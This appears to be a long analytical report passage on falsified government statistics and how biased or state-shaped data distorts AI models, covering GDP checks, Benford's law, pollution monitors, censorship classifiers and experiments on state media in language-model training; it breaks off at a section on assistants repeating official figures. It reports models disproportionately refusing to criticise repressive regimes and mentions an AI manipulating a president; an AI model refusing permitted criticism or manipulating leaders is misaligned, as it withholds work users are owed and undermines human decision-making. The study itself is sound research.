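Wallace's test accounts for steady changes in how much electricity a province needs, but not for a real change that coincides with a new leader. It also reveals little about the size of the falsification. *China inflates its GDP statistics*, an article on the political science website Good Authority, points out that unreliable figures in turnover years do not show a bias over the longer run. If officials exaggerated by the same amount every year, the test would find nothing. Officials also have a reason to falsify an indicator once it is well known enough to be named after a premier.

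Chen, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *A Forensic Examination of China's National Accounts*, tried to estimate the total size of the falsification. China's National Bureau of Statistics knows that local governments exaggerate, and since the mid-2000s it has reduced their figures by an average of about 5 per cent of GDP when calculating the national total. The researchers examined whether that reduction was large enough and traced the excess in local figures to industrial output and, on the spending side, to investment.

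Chen and colleagues used value-added tax receipts to make an independent estimate of the output of industrial, wholesale and retail firms. Firms pay this tax on the difference between what they sell and what they buy in, and GDP is roughly the sum of those differences. If a province reports that industrial output rose by 12 per cent while the tax its factories paid rose by 7 per cent at an unchanged rate, the five-point gap needs an explanation. Tax receipts are harder to fake than output reports because an invented sale creates a tax bill that somebody has to pay. Chen and colleagues also made a separate estimate from local indicators that officials have less reason to manipulate.

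Both methods suggested that local exaggeration grew after 2008 while the bureau's correction did not. Chen and colleagues estimate that national growth between 2008 and 2016 was 1.7 percentage points a year lower than the official rate, and that investment's share of GDP in 2016 was 7 points lower than reported. If official growth was about 8 per cent a year, the economy would be about 12 per cent smaller than reported after eight years. In a version that also re-estimates construction firms, the difference in growth is 1.8 points a year for 2010 to 2016.

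Tax receipts grow faster than the economy when inspectors catch more evasion, and more slowly when taxes are cut. China was also moving service firms from an older business tax to value-added tax between 2012 and 2016, which complicates comparisons over the period. The estimate is therefore stronger evidence that the bureau corrected too little than it is for the exact figure of 1.7 points.

### Patterns in the numbers themselves

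Some tests need no outside data and look for signs that people made up the reported figures. The best known uses Benford's law, which describes how often each digit comes first in many collections of numbers. The share of numbers that start with the digit d is log₁₀(1 + 1/d), so about 30 per cent start with 1, 18 per cent with 2 and fewer than 5 per cent with 9.

Growth shows why low first digits are so common. A budget of €100 million that grows by 10 per cent a year takes more than seven years to reach €200 million, and its first digit is 1 throughout that time. It takes only about 13 months to grow from €900 million to €1 billion. People who make up numbers tend to spread their first digits too evenly from 1 to 9.

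Suppose an auditor examines 200 figures from a ministry. Benford's law predicts that about 60 will start with 1 and about 9 with 9, but the auditor finds 44 and 20. The usual test squares the difference between the actual and predicted count for each digit, divides it by the predicted count, and adds the results for all nine digits. The digits 1 and 9 alone contribute about 17, so the total is above 15.5. That would happen less than one time in 20 if the figures followed the law, so the auditor has a reason to look at the ministry's records.

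In 2011 the economist Bernhard Rauch and three colleagues applied this kind of test to the deficit-related data that EU members had reported to Eurostat. Among the euro countries, Greece's figures deviated most from Benford's law. This agrees with what Eurostat's investigators had found, but the study came after the scandal, so it does not show that the test would have detected the false figures in time. Martinez cites a 2013 paper by Michalski and Stoltz which found that balance of payments data also fail to follow the law. These data record countries' dealings with the rest of the world.

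The Benford's law test misses some of the most common kinds of falsification. Multiplying every figure by 1.2 leaves the pattern of first digits intact. The test would also have missed one of Greece's best-documented changes, in which officials cut an interest payment from €495 million to €45 million, because the first digit was still 4. Anyone who knows about the test can use a computer to invent figures that pass it. Genuine data can fail the test too, because the law applies to numbers that range over several orders of magnitude. For example, poverty rates that all lie between 10 and 40 per cent would never start with 9.

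Another sign of false figures is a cluster of results just past a target. Good Authority's *Here's why it matters that China is admitting that its statistics are unreliable* describes work by Zhang and colleagues, who found that very few Chinese provinces reported growth just below their target and many reported growth just above it. Officials might have produced that pattern by altering figures, or by speeding up a construction project in December to reach the target honestly, and the reported numbers would look the same in both cases.

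### Automatic monitors

A better test is possible when a government replaces officials' reports with instrument readings. Chinese cities used to report their own air pollution to the central government, which judged them partly on the results. China then introduced automatic monitors, and cities switched over on different days.

Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem*, made 654 comparisons of pollution readings from just before and just after the switch to automatic monitoring. This method, called regression discontinuity, relies on real pollution changing gradually from one week to the next. A cold spell or a factory closure might disturb one comparison, but it would not coincide with the switch in city after city. Reported levels of PM10, the airborne particles small enough to breathe in, rose by 35 per cent at once and stayed up. With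 that increase, a city that had been reporting 100 micrograms per cubic metre would have reported 135 afterwards. If the new readings were right, the old reports had left out about a quarter of the pollution.

The false figures had affected people's behaviour, and those who believed them had probably bought too little protection. After automation, online searches for face masks and air filters rose. *Replication*, a re-examination of the study by Garnache, Ghosh and Gibney, gives the increase for face masks as 200 per cent.

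Some of the 35 per cent may have been honest error. The new machines could have measured more accurately or been installed in different places, and Greenstone and colleagues describe the earlier information as biased and imperfect. Their working paper found under-reporting was greater in poorer and more polluted cities. Officials there had more to hide, but they may also have had worse equipment.

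Among checks on Chinese figures, comparing official and outside readings of the same air relies least on assumptions about how different things are related. The method works only for quantities that an instrument can measure directly, which excludes poverty and unemployment. Officials can still tamper with the instruments. In 2016, environmental officials in Xi'an stuffed cotton into the air intakes of automatic monitors, and a court later convicted them.

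The monitors also worked because the central government wanted accurate readings. The American Economic Association's *Automating air pollution monitoring* (2022) concludes that technology can help a central government supervise the local officials whose reports it depends on. Technology would help much less if the central government controlled the instruments and wanted false readings.

### Using AI to find statistical fraud

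In 2024 China's National Bureau of Statistics said it would use AI and big data to fight statistical fraud. It has published little about how many cases these tools have found or how often they have wrongly flagged a county.

Jiang and Wallace (2017), in *Informal Institutions and Authoritarian Information Systems*, measured falsification by estimating a "plausible growth rate" and subtracting it from reported growth. If the plausible rate is 7 per cent and a place reported 10, the measure is three percentage points. They made the estimates with a random forest, a program that builds many decision trees from random parts of the data and averages their predictions. The appeal for a statistics bureau is that such a program can weigh many indicators at once and score every locality as soon as the figures arrive.

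If the program learns from figures that officials had already inflated, it will classify some inflated figures as plausible. It would then flag a county that exaggerates more than its neighbours but miss an exaggeration that they all share.

False alarms are another difficulty. Suppose 150 of 3,000 counties falsify their figures, and a program catches 80 per cent of them but wrongly flags 10 per cent of the honest ones. It will flag 120 guilty counties and 285 innocent ones, so about seven in ten flags will be false. Inspectors would still do better to start with those 405 counties than with a random selection, but they could not treat a flag as proof. The bureau would also choose which flags to follow up, and it has no obvious reason to run such a program on its own national total.

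### Private data and the problem of calibration

Companies now hold detailed data on prices, payments and jobs, and some of it can expose a false official figure. The economist Alberto Cavallo used prices that supermarkets in five Latin American countries posted online between 2007 and 2011 to calculate a price index for each country. In Brazil, Chile and Colombia, the online index stayed close to official inflation. In Argentina, it showed inflation almost three times the official rate. The match in Brazil, Chile and Colombia shows that the method works where official figures are sound, which makes the Argentine result persuasive.

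Private data such as online prices are more useful for checking an official consumer price index than for replacing it. Supermarket websites cover food and household goods but not rents, bus fares or school fees, and the weights for combining the prices into one rate usually come from an official survey. A private supplier can also raise its fees, change its methods or close down without consulting anyone who relies on it. A government can put pressure on it too, as Argentina did when it fined consultancies for publishing their own inflation estimates.

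Many other outside checks depend on official figures too. Martinez told the Harris School of Public Policy's *Luis Martinez Exposes Way Dictators Exaggerate Economic Performance* that he first established the relationship between lights and growth in democracies with reliable self-reported data. The 35 per cent figure therefore measures exaggeration relative to what democracies report. If democracies themselves overstated growth by 5 per cent, autocracies' true exaggeration would be about 42 per cent, and no one could detect this from the lights alone.

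The dependence becomes more serious when researchers borrow an elasticity from one setting to estimate growth in another. They have to do this where local GDP figures are missing or untrustworthy, which is where an outside check would be most valuable. Gibson, Kim and Li describe a study of India's sudden withdrawal of high-value banknotes in 2016. Its researchers estimated that the lights of affected districts fell by 12 percentage points, multiplied this by an elasticity of 0.3 from earlier national data, and concluded that output had fallen by 3.6 points. With an elasticity of 0.1, which is closer to what studies of American and Chinese counties and states have found for changes over time, the fall would have been 1.2 points. If the government had honestly reported a fall of 1.2 points, a reader comparing that figure with the first estimate would suspect it of hiding two-thirds of the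 damage.

There is also no standard correction. Gibson, Kim and Li found that switching from county to province data raised the elasticity between lights and GDP in China, while switching from county to state data lowered it in the United States, where lights have been dimming even as GDP grows.

The comparison of sensors in rural China has a related problem, because it judged each sensor partly by how well its readings matched official county GDP, which local officials in China are known to alter. A poor match could mean that lights are a bad measure of rural output or that the output figures are false. Gibson, Zhang and colleagues partly avoided this by also using census records of every household in 265 townships, and lights predicted those inconsistently too. They recommend continued investment in surveys, and in most countries the statistical office runs the largest ones.

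## Theory: what false figures do to a model and to those who rely on it

An outside check can show that a figure is false, but not how the figure affects a model trained on it. The effect depends mainly on whether the errors in the data cancel out. Simple algebra shows why, and helps explain why some writers expect AI to leave autocrats better informed while others expect it to leave them worse informed.

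### Random error and bias

A reported figure has three parts:

y = t + e + b(r)

Here t is the true value and e is random error, such as a mistyped price, which is as likely to be too high as too low and averages zero. The last term, b(r), is the bias of r, the authority that reports the figure. An honest office with sound methods has a bias of zero, while a county that adds a point to its growth rate every year has a bias of one point.

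Suppose many regions each have true growth of 4 per cent, but their reports overstate it by one point on average, with a typical random error of one point. The average of 100 reports will be about 5 per cent, give or take 0.1 points. With 10,000 reports, the average will still be about 5 per cent, give or take 0.01 points. More data makes the average more precise but does not remove the one-point bias.

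A model trained to minimise squared error also learns any average bias in its labels, however large the training set is. Mathematically, training moves each prediction towards the average label of cases with the same inputs, and that average is the true value plus the average bias. *Towards a New Understanding of the Training of Neural Networks* (2019) shows that enough training data can overcome random errors in labels, although the model needs more examples than it would with clean ones. But according to *Mitigating Label Bias via Decoupled Confident Learning* (2023), methods for learning from faulty labels usually assume that the errors are random or depend only on the category. It also cites research in which collecting more data made a model more biased because the developers had overlooked bias in the labels.

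When labels record only yes or no, falsifying some of the positive ones can lead a model to miss every positive case. *Recovering from Biased Data* (2019) analyses a case in which some of one group's positive labels become negative and none change the other way. Suppose that 70 of every 100 households with the same characteristics are poor. If officials record 15 of the 70 as not poor, 55 households still carry the label "poor", and the model that makes the fewest errors on the records will class all 100 as poor. If officials record 30 of the 70 as not poor, only 40 carry the label, and the model with the fewest errors will class all 100 as not poor, missing all 70 poor households.

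### Honest and exaggerating regions

Suppose that half of a country's regions report their growth honestly and half multiply it by 1.35, roughly the exaggeration that Martinez estimated for autocracies. A model predicts growth from inputs such as electricity use, which track true growth perfectly and look the same in both kinds of region. The example leaves out random error to keep the sums simple.

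When true growth is 4 per cent, an honest region reports 4 and an exaggerating one reports 5.4. If the inputs show which kind of region it is, the model learns to predict 4 for the first and 5.4 for the second. Both predictions match the official figures, so the model gets a perfect score when tested against them. If the inputs don't show the kind of region, the model predicts the average, 4.7, for both.

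| | Model with region type | Model without region type |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction for an honest region | 4.0 | 4.7 |
| Prediction for an exaggerating region | 5.4 | 4.7 |
| Average squared error against official figures | 0 | 0.49 |
| Average squared error against true growth | 0.98 | 0.49 |

Developers who relied on the official test would choose the model with region type because it scores better, although its squared error against the truth is twice as large. The model without region type is wrong about every region, including those that reported accurate figures.

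The choice of model also determines who gets public money. Suppose the government reserves a grant for regions growing by less than 4.5 per cent. Every region with true growth of 4 per cent should receive it. If the government uses the official figures, or the model that includes region type, the honest regions get the grant and the exaggerating ones lose it through their own false reports. If it uses the model without region type, none of them gets the grant, and the honest regions lose it because other regions lied. That model's predictions are 1.175 times true growth, so only regions really growing by less than 3.83 per cent qualify. An exaggerating region growing by 3.5 per cent gets the grant because the model predicts 4.1 per cent, although its own report of 4.7 per cent would have disqualified it.

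A small independent sample is enough to expose the error. Suppose surveyors who do not answer to the regions measure growth in 50 of them, chosen at random from those with true growth of about 4 per cent. Each measurement is typically off by a point in either direction. The predictions of the model without region type would exceed the surveyors' results by 0.7 points on average, while chance alone would typically shift that average by only 0.14. The surveyors need not be very accurate, as long as their errors are unrelated to the officials'. Once the government knows that the predictions are 1.175 times the true figures, it can divide them by that number or raise the grant's limit to 5.29. To repair the model that includes region type, it would need a separate correction for each kind of region.

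True figures can also help developers choose training data. Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, studied a simplified setting in which half the training labels are right and the rest contain a systematic error. They proved that if a developer trains on all the data and then adjusts the model using a small set of correct examples, some error remains however much training data the developer adds. If the developer instead uses that set to decide which training examples to keep, the error shrinks towards zero as the training data grow, even if the set has only four examples.

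The proof assumes a perfect search through every possible selection of training data. Driss and colleagues also tested a practical version on models that score chatbots' answers. They mixed 10,000 examples flagged as coming from bots or hostile users into the training data, then used 3,000 carefully chosen examples to set the weight of each training example. This weighting restored the models' performance in almost all cases. Both the proof and the experiment depend on having some good data to select, so the method would not help if every region exaggerated.

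### What superiors reward

One explanation of the bias from political theory is that subordinates report what their superiors reward. *Dysmemic Pressure* (2025) summarises a model from the economist Prendergast's 1993 paper "A Theory of 'Yes Men'". In the model, a manager judges a subordinate partly by personal opinion, and the subordinate's work is hard to check. A report that contradicts the manager's beliefs may look incompetent or prompt an audit, so the subordinate, even one not inclined to flatter, shifts it towards what the manager already thinks. Nian's *Curbing Bureaucratic Information Manipulation* (2023) describes a similar incentive in China, where superiors rely heavily on growth to judge local leaders and have few other sources of information.

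*The Mandarin Model of Growth* (Xiong 2018) models these incentives in the Chinese economy. In the model, the central government judges governors by the output they report and also taxes their regions on it, so exaggeration helps a governor's career but costs the region money. Xiong proves that, under certain conditions, exaggeration rises with the governor's career incentives and falls as the central tax rate rises.

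In this model, governors keep exaggerating even though the central government expects it. Xiong's model concerns output rather than growth, but the example of the regions illustrates its logic. If the central government assumes that every governor multiplies growth by 1.35, it will divide every report by 1.35. An honest governor who reports 4 per cent will then seem to have achieved only about 3 per cent, so honesty puts a governor at a disadvantage even though the central government is not deceived.

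A ruler who knows the size of the bias can therefore remove it, and a developer can apply the same correction to the training data. Rulers misjudge the true figures when the bias changes, or differs between officials, in ways they do not know about. Xiong thinks it unrealistic that Beijing anticipates everything local governments do, and more likely that it finds out late.

### The dictator's dilemma

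Political scientists use the term "dictator's dilemma" for a ruler's inability to learn the true state of the country from people who are afraid to report it. Putkaradze (2024), in *The Dictator's Dilemma*, turned the idea into a pair of equations. In their simplest form, they are:

dv = α(e − v)dt + σdW

de = −k|v|dt

The gap between the country's actual result and the ruler's goal is v, so v = −5 means a shortfall of five units. Advisers misreport this gap by e, so the ruler sees only v − e. If v is −5 and e is −4, the reports show a shortfall of one. In the first equation, the ruler corrects the reported gap at a speed α, while random shocks such as bad harvests, σdW, push the country off course. In the second, the advisers' misreporting grows in proportion to the true gap, at rate k, and always makes the result look better.

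Putkaradze sets α at 0.5 and k at 0.05 a month. If there are no shocks and the advisers start out honest, a shortfall of 5 shrinks to about 0.7 in the first year. But the advisers have begun to understate it, so the ruler stops correcting too early, and the misreporting compounds. In less than five years the shortfall is back to 5, and the advisers are hiding about 5.5, so the ruler believes that the country is slightly ahead of its goal.

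The decline follows mathematically from the assumptions, chiefly that advisers never reduce their misreporting. Putkaradze assumes this because an adviser who became more truthful would have to explain why things had suddenly got worse. When he let advisers retract while the gap was small, most simulated countries settled close to the goal. After he added ten large shocks over 40 years, only some remained stable.

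Putkaradze doubts that many dictators have advisers skilful enough to do this, because dictators choose them partly for loyalty. The working paper *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* explains that choice with a separate model, in which repression raises what a dictator stands to lose, so loyalty comes to matter more than competence and bad decisions become more likely. Consulting more people does not help in Putkaradze's model. Even with ten advisers, the average report drifts away from the truth because they all misreport in the same direction.

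The model's logic is stronger than its timetable, which is largely assumed. Putkaradze finds that a dictatorship loses its early advantage by about the time a democracy would have changed its government. But he chose k by assuming that errors grow a hundredfold in eight years, a period he took from the usual limits on democratic leaders' time in office. The paper also matches the model to Soviet grain production from 1928 to 1940, but a single series of 13 years is a weak test of a general theory.

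### Would AI help the ruler?

In *Why Technology Favors Tyranny*, the historian Yuval Noah Harari (2018) argues that AI could remove this handicap. He describes democracy and dictatorship as two ways of processing data. In the twentieth century, nobody could process all of a country's information in one place fast enough to make good decisions, so democracies, which spread the work among many people and institutions, did better. AI can process enormous amounts of information centrally, and it works better with more of it. His example is a government that makes all its citizens have their DNA sequenced and hand over their medical records, which would give it a great advantage in genetics over countries that keep such data private.

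Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022), in *Spirals of Delusion*, reach the opposite conclusion. They argue that autocracies have few ways to discover their mistakes, because elections, courts and newspapers cannot freely contradict the leadership. Officials falsify the data, and the leader's ideology influences what the models look for and how people interpret the results. The models then return the leader's prejudices in a form that looks objective. Democracies also build biased systems, but the people those systems harm can see the bias and protest. In one of their examples, from the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, the authorities in Wuhan did not use China's online disease-reporting system and kept announcing that there were no new cases until after important political meetings.

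The two sides mostly address different kinds of error. Harari's argument works for random error and missing information, which more data can reduce, while Farrell and colleagues are concerned with bias, which more data cannot reduce. Harari is probably right about genetics, because a DNA sequence does not affect the career of the technician who records it. But a growth rate affects the career of the governor who reports it, so collecting more reports from governors would not remove the bias. Whether AI improves a ruler's knowledge therefore depends on which data it uses and who gains from falsifying them.

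"Spirals" implies that errors grow, and in the example of the regions they would grow if staff corrected only the low figures. Suppose the statistical office uses the model without region type to check new reports, and staff replace any figure below the prediction with the prediction itself. They raise the honest regions' 4 per cent to 4.7 and leave the exaggerated 5.4 alone. A model retrained on those figures would predict 5.05, and after a few more rounds nearly every region with true growth of 4 per cent would have an official rate of about 5.4. If staff also lowered the high reports to the prediction, all the figures would stay at 4.7 and the spiral would stop. The spiral therefore depends on officials questioning low figures more readily than high ones, which is plausible, but the essay does not measure how often it happens.

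In *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (2023), Farrell described the essay's bold statements as "plausibility claims" and pointed to Eddie Yang's experiment on censorship as better evidence. Even if the essay is right that AI leaves autocrats worse informed, their governments will not necessarily fall. The Chinese Communist Party has ruled since 1949, often with very poor statistics.

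Harari has also become less confident that AI favours dictators. In the SpotMedia interview *AI is not all good news for dictators*, he says that dictatorships are far more vulnerable than democracies to a takeover by algorithms, because in a decentralised system an AI that manipulated the president could still face opposition from Congress, the courts and the media. His argument concerns who holds power and does not settle the question of biased data.

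### Where to set the threshold

Even if all the data were honest, a ruler would have to decide when to act on a prediction. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, call this "the autocrat's calibration dilemma". Suppose a system gives every citizen a risk score from 0 to 100. If the police question everyone who scores above 20, they will catch more of the government's real opponents than if they wait for a score of 80, but also question and anger more harmless people. As long as some harmless people score higher than some real opponents, no threshold eliminates both kinds of error. The same is true of any prediction system, including a democracy's fraud detector.

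False alarms are an even bigger problem here than in the search for dishonest counties, because real opponents are much rarer. Suppose one citizen in 10,000 is a threat, and the system correctly classifies 99 per cent of threats and 99 per cent of everyone else. In a city of a million people, it will flag 99 of the 100 threats along with 9,999 harmless people, so only about one flag in 100 will be correct.

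Anastasopoulos and Lian say that no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic. It cannot change how rare the threats are, but greater accuracy would change the result. If the system were right 99.99 per cent of the time, it would flag about 100 threats and 100 harmless people, so half its flags would be correct. Their conclusion depends on accuracy staying well below that level. They argue that it will, because people change their behaviour to avoid detection and officials distort the data. Both effects are plausible, but neither sets a known limit on accuracy.

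They also predict "threshold whiplash", in which a government tightens its controls, provokes a backlash and abruptly loosens them. Their main example is China's zero-Covid policy, under which a colour-coded health status on people's phones decided whether they could travel. After protests across the country in November 2022, the government lifted most restrictions on 7 December. The sequence fits the theory, but the policy was also damaging the economy and straining local administrations, so the protests may not have been the main reason it was lifted.

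In 2022, officials in Henan province reportedly turned bank depositors' Covid-19 health codes red to stop them from travelling to a protest. A model trained on those codes to predict infections would have learned from cases that did not exist.

False records can also mislead a ruler about how well the threshold is working. Local officials may leave incidents out of their reports when the centre demands evidence of stability, or exaggerate threats when it demands evidence of vigilance. Suppose that 100 protests take place and the system predicted 60 of them. Officials cannot easily hide a protest that the centre was expecting, but they report only 10 of the other 40. The records will show 70 protests, and the system will appear to have missed 14 per cent of them instead of 40 per cent. A ruler who judged the system by those records would see little reason to lower the threshold.

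## Experiments: what models learn from state-shaped data

In theory, a model reproduces any consistent bias in its training data. Researchers have tested this with text that governments write or censor, most of it Chinese, and measured how it changes a model's opinions and its ability to recognise dissent. Others have tested how accurately AI assistants repeat official figures. None of the experiments below trained a model on a falsified statistical series, so they provide only indirect evidence about that case.

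### Two encyclopedias

Before chatbots became common, many language programs relied on word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers. A program calculates the numbers from nearby words, so words with similar uses get similar lists. *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (Yang and Roberts, 2021) compared embeddings calculated from Baidu Baike, a Chinese online encyclopedia, with embeddings calculated from the Chinese-language Wikipedia, which China regularly blocks but does not censor. The two sets linked different adjectives to concepts such as democracy and freedom, and to people and events in Chinese history.

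The encyclopedias also have different writers, so censorship may not explain the whole gap. The comparison did not show whether state-approved text would matter when it is only part of the far larger collections used to train today's models.

### State media in the training data

In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched CulturaX, an open collection of web pages for training language models, for wording that matched what they call state-coordinated media. They used two sets of examples: 530,694 newspaper articles based on scripts from the central government, and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the political ideas of President Xi Jinping.

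The researchers compared the five-word sequences in each page with those in the state articles and scored the overlap from 0 to 1. They counted a score of 0.2 or more as a match because web pages also contain menus and advertisements, which lower the score. Of about 189 million Chinese pages, 3.1 million (1.64 per cent) matched.

The match rate varied widely by topic. Pages that mentioned football or the weather matched at about the overall rate, but the rate for pages that mentioned political leaders and institutions ranged from 3 to 24 per cent. Only 12 per cent of the matching pages came from known government or news websites, so a developer who excluded those sites would keep nearly nine in ten of the matching pages.

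Waight and colleagues also report 41 times as many matching pages as pages from the Chinese Wikipedia. This ratio overstates the state's presence relative to Wikipedia's, because it counts state text copied anywhere on the web but only those Wikipedia pages that come from the site itself. When they searched for copied Wikipedia text in the same way, the ratio was 12 to one.

Companies do not publish the training data of their commercial models, so the researchers tested what the models could complete from memory. They picked 1,000 phrases of 20 words typical of the state articles and about as many typical of other Chinese web pages. They gave the first ten words of each phrase to models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and counted the phrase as memorised if the model's completion was close to the real ending. The models had memorised between 3 and almost 10 per cent of the state phrases, a rate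 at least as high as for the other phrases. The state phrases were also less predictable on a standard measure, so lucky guesses are an unlikely explanation. The companies' training data therefore probably included such text, but the test does not measure how much.

### Training a model on state articles

To test whether this text changes a model's answers, the researchers trained a small open model, Meta's Llama 2 13B, on additional text. Its original training had included very little Chinese. Training a large model with and without the text would have been ideal but was too expensive.

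Researchers continued pretraining a language model on one of three sets of Chinese documents: scripted articles, unscripted articles from state-controlled media on similar topics and dates, or ordinary web pages. After every 6,400 documents, they saved a copy of the model and trained it on the same English examples of how to answer questions. GPT-4o then compared each copy's answers to 144 questions about China with the original model's and picked the answer more favourable to the Chinese government.

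After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the copy won almost 80 per cent of the comparisons. It would have won about half if the extra training had made no difference. The other two sets of documents also raised the rate, but by less. Some of the effect therefore comes from reading Chinese text of any kind, and the scripts add to it. The difference between the sets may understate the state's influence, since censors also shape what appears in unscripted articles and on ordinary web pages.

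The 80 per cent win rate measures how often the answers became more favourable, not by how much, so a slight change of tone in every answer could produce a high score. The answers to one question, "Is China an autocracy?", suggest that the change was sometimes large. The original model and the copy trained on 64,000 ordinary web pages both answered that China was an autocratic country. After training on 64,000 scripted articles, the model answered that China was a democratic country whose socialist system reflected "people's democracy".

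The effect was strongest for questions in Chinese. It also appeared in Japanese and, to a lesser extent, Korean. Both languages share some written characters with Chinese, so the model processes parts of them in the same way.

The experiment's main weakness is that Llama 2 was trained on the state articles last, and text used late in training tends to change a model more than text used earlier. In commercial training, the same articles would be scattered among far more text. Waight and colleagues therefore present the experiment as evidence that the mechanism is plausible, and say they do not know how closely it resembles commercial training.

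### The same question in two languages

If a commercial model has learned from state media, its answers about China should be more favourable in Chinese than in English, because a model draws more heavily on training text in the language of the question. Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in both languages. They translated each answer into the other language, so that the nine research assistants who compared the answers read both in the same language and could not tell which had originally been written in Chinese.

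The assistants rated the answer to the Chinese-language question as more favourable to China 75.3 per cent of the time. For questions that were not about China, the figure was 52.8 per cent, about what guessing would produce. This control rules out the explanation that the model is simply more polite in Chinese.

The researchers also used AI models as judges for a wider comparison. The rate was 68.8 per cent for Claude Sonnet and 88.2 per cent for the larger Claude Opus, and it rose from 72.6 per cent for GPT-3.5 to 84.0 per cent for GPT-4o. Because a model may share the slant of answers from its own family, they had people label a sample and used those labels to correct the results, which remained similar.

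The answers in Chinese were also more favourable when the questions came from ordinary people. The researchers took 822 questions mentioning Xi or the Communist Party from a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and 130 from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. In half of the political requests they sampled from the ChatGPT conversations, users wanted the model to write something for them, such as a school essay, so the slant could end up in a document under the user's name.

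Besides training data, a company's adjustments to a model after pretraining could affect its answers, and developers in China are directly accountable to the government. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 gave answers more favourable to China than GPT-4o's on 99 per cent of the questions, in both languages. The Oversight Board's *An Export We Don't Want* found that models were more than twice as likely to refuse to criticise repressive regimes, such as those of Saudi Arabia and Thailand, as they were to refuse to criticise permissive ones, such as those of Chile and Japan. The board, which reviews content decisions at Meta, said it did not know why. Such refusals could come from safety training that makes a model cautious about offending anyone, even without any state text in its training data.

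To see whether the pattern extended beyond China, Waight and colleagues chose 37 countries that each contain at least 70 per cent of the speakers of their national language, so text in that language comes mostly from one media system. They asked four commercial models about each country's leaders and institutions, in the national language and in English, and compared the answers with the country's press freedom score. Answers in the national language favoured the government more in countries where the press was less free. In the countries with the freest press, they were about as favourable as the answers in English, or slightly less so.

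The researchers tested whether some languages produce warmer answers by asking about the United States and China in each language, and the pattern disappeared. The pattern remained when they replaced English with Spanish or Chinese as the comparison language. But countries differ in more than press freedom. A country with a controlled press may also have a poorer population that publishes less online, so official text would make up a larger share of what is online even if censorship were mild. Waight and colleagues call this result correlational and base their argument on all six studies together.

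Waight and colleagues ran most of these tests between late 2023 and early 2025, and later repeated the memory test, the two-language test and the country comparison on newer models. The newer models completed far more of the state phrases from memory, and all of them still answered more favourably about Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. Across 38 countries, the correlation between press freedom and favourable answers was −0.89, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship.

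Companies could hide the difference between languages, for example by translating every question into English before the model answers. As Waight and colleagues point out, the state's text would still be in the training data.

### Censorship and missing examples

Censorship removes text from the training data, whereas propaganda adds it. Eddie Yang, who co-wrote the encyclopedia study, tested how that removal affects AI that a government uses for its own censorship.

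Yang's experiment, as Farrell describes it, started with 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social network similar to Twitter. Chinese censors use classifiers, programs that sort posts into categories such as harmless and sensitive. To approximate these tools, Yang scored the posts' political sensitivity with a model from a Chinese social media company. Yang writes in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* that such a classifier became less accurate as repression increased, especially during political crises.

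People who expect punishment avoid writing certain things, and censors delete much of what others write, so the classifier has few examples of dissent to learn from. In a crisis, people suddenly say what they had kept to themselves, in words the classifier has never seen. An early abstract of the research, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), calls this the "Digital Dictator's Dilemma".

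Adding censored posts led to only negligible improvements. To see why, suppose that a complaint would appear in one post in 1,000 if people wrote freely, but appears in one in a million on a censored network. Ten million censored posts would contain about ten examples of it, and another ten million would add about ten more, while just 100,000 posts from an uncensored network would add about 100.

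Yang found this effect in practice when he added posts on similar subjects by Chinese-language Twitter users, which significantly improved the classifier's accuracy. A censor can therefore benefit from free speech in other countries. In *The Authoritarian Data Problem*, Yang and Roberts (2023) describe influence in both directions, with propaganda and censorship also affecting AI developed in democracies.

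Law (2026) writes in *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* that studies simulating the addition of foreign data found that it did not make up for the bias in the censored data. One reason, according to Law, a former Hong Kong legislator and democracy activist, is that people on Weibo use puns and coded phrases that users of Western platforms don't need. This is consistent with Farrell's account, since added data can improve a classifier a good deal without making it as accurate as it would be in a freer country. Human censors still decide the ambiguous cases.

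The closest equivalent in official statistics is suppression. If a statistical office stopped publishing poverty rates for its poorest districts, a model trained on the remaining districts would see few examples of severe poverty, and more data from those districts would not help. Outside data might help, as the Twitter posts did in Yang's experiment. But the censor in that experiment had a reason to look for better data because it wanted an accurate classifier, whereas a government hiding poverty may prefer the inaccurate model.

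### From tone to numbers

A model could praise a government and still give the country's true inflation rate, or repeat a false rate in a neutral voice. Some of the scripted articles in Waight and colleagues' collection probably contained official growth rates, but the judges were asked only which answer reflected better on China. The results therefore support the claim that state text can change what a model says, but they don't show how easily a particular figure gets into its answers.

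Waight and colleagues expect an institution's influence to be strongest when it produces a great deal of text, words its main ideas consistently, and publishes in a language that is scarce online and mostly confined to one country. Headline statistics are repeated very consistently, because newspapers copy a growth rate digit for digit. But they are not confined to one language, because international organisations and foreign newspapers repeat them in English. A false figure can therefore spread well beyond its own language, as can its critics' estimates. A model asked about Argentina's inflation rate for 2010 would probably have been trained on both the official rate and the much higher private ones.

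A small study by the same team comes closer to official facts. It examined how models answer questions about vaccination schedules, using 41 different schedules from more than 59 countries. The results suggested that public health authorities can also influence models, and that it matters whether a language is spoken mainly in one country. However, a vaccination schedule is a decision, so the authority that publishes it cannot be wrong about it in the way that a statistical office can be wrong about prices.

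The Llama experiment could be adapted to test figures directly, using inflation data from Argentina. Alberto Cavallo's online price index covers some of the same years as the falsified official one. A researcher could write two sets of Spanish news articles that differed only in their inflation rates, further pretrain a copy of the same open model on each set, and ask both copies about prices, wages and poverty in those years. Varying the share of articles with the false rate would show how much independent reporting it takes to outweigh an official figure.

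### How accurately assistants repeat official figures

A model can spread a false official figure only if it repeats the figure correctly. But in the IMF paper *StatGPT*, Tebrake, Boukherouaa and colleagues (2026) found that general-purpose assistants frequently give plausible but wrong numbers.

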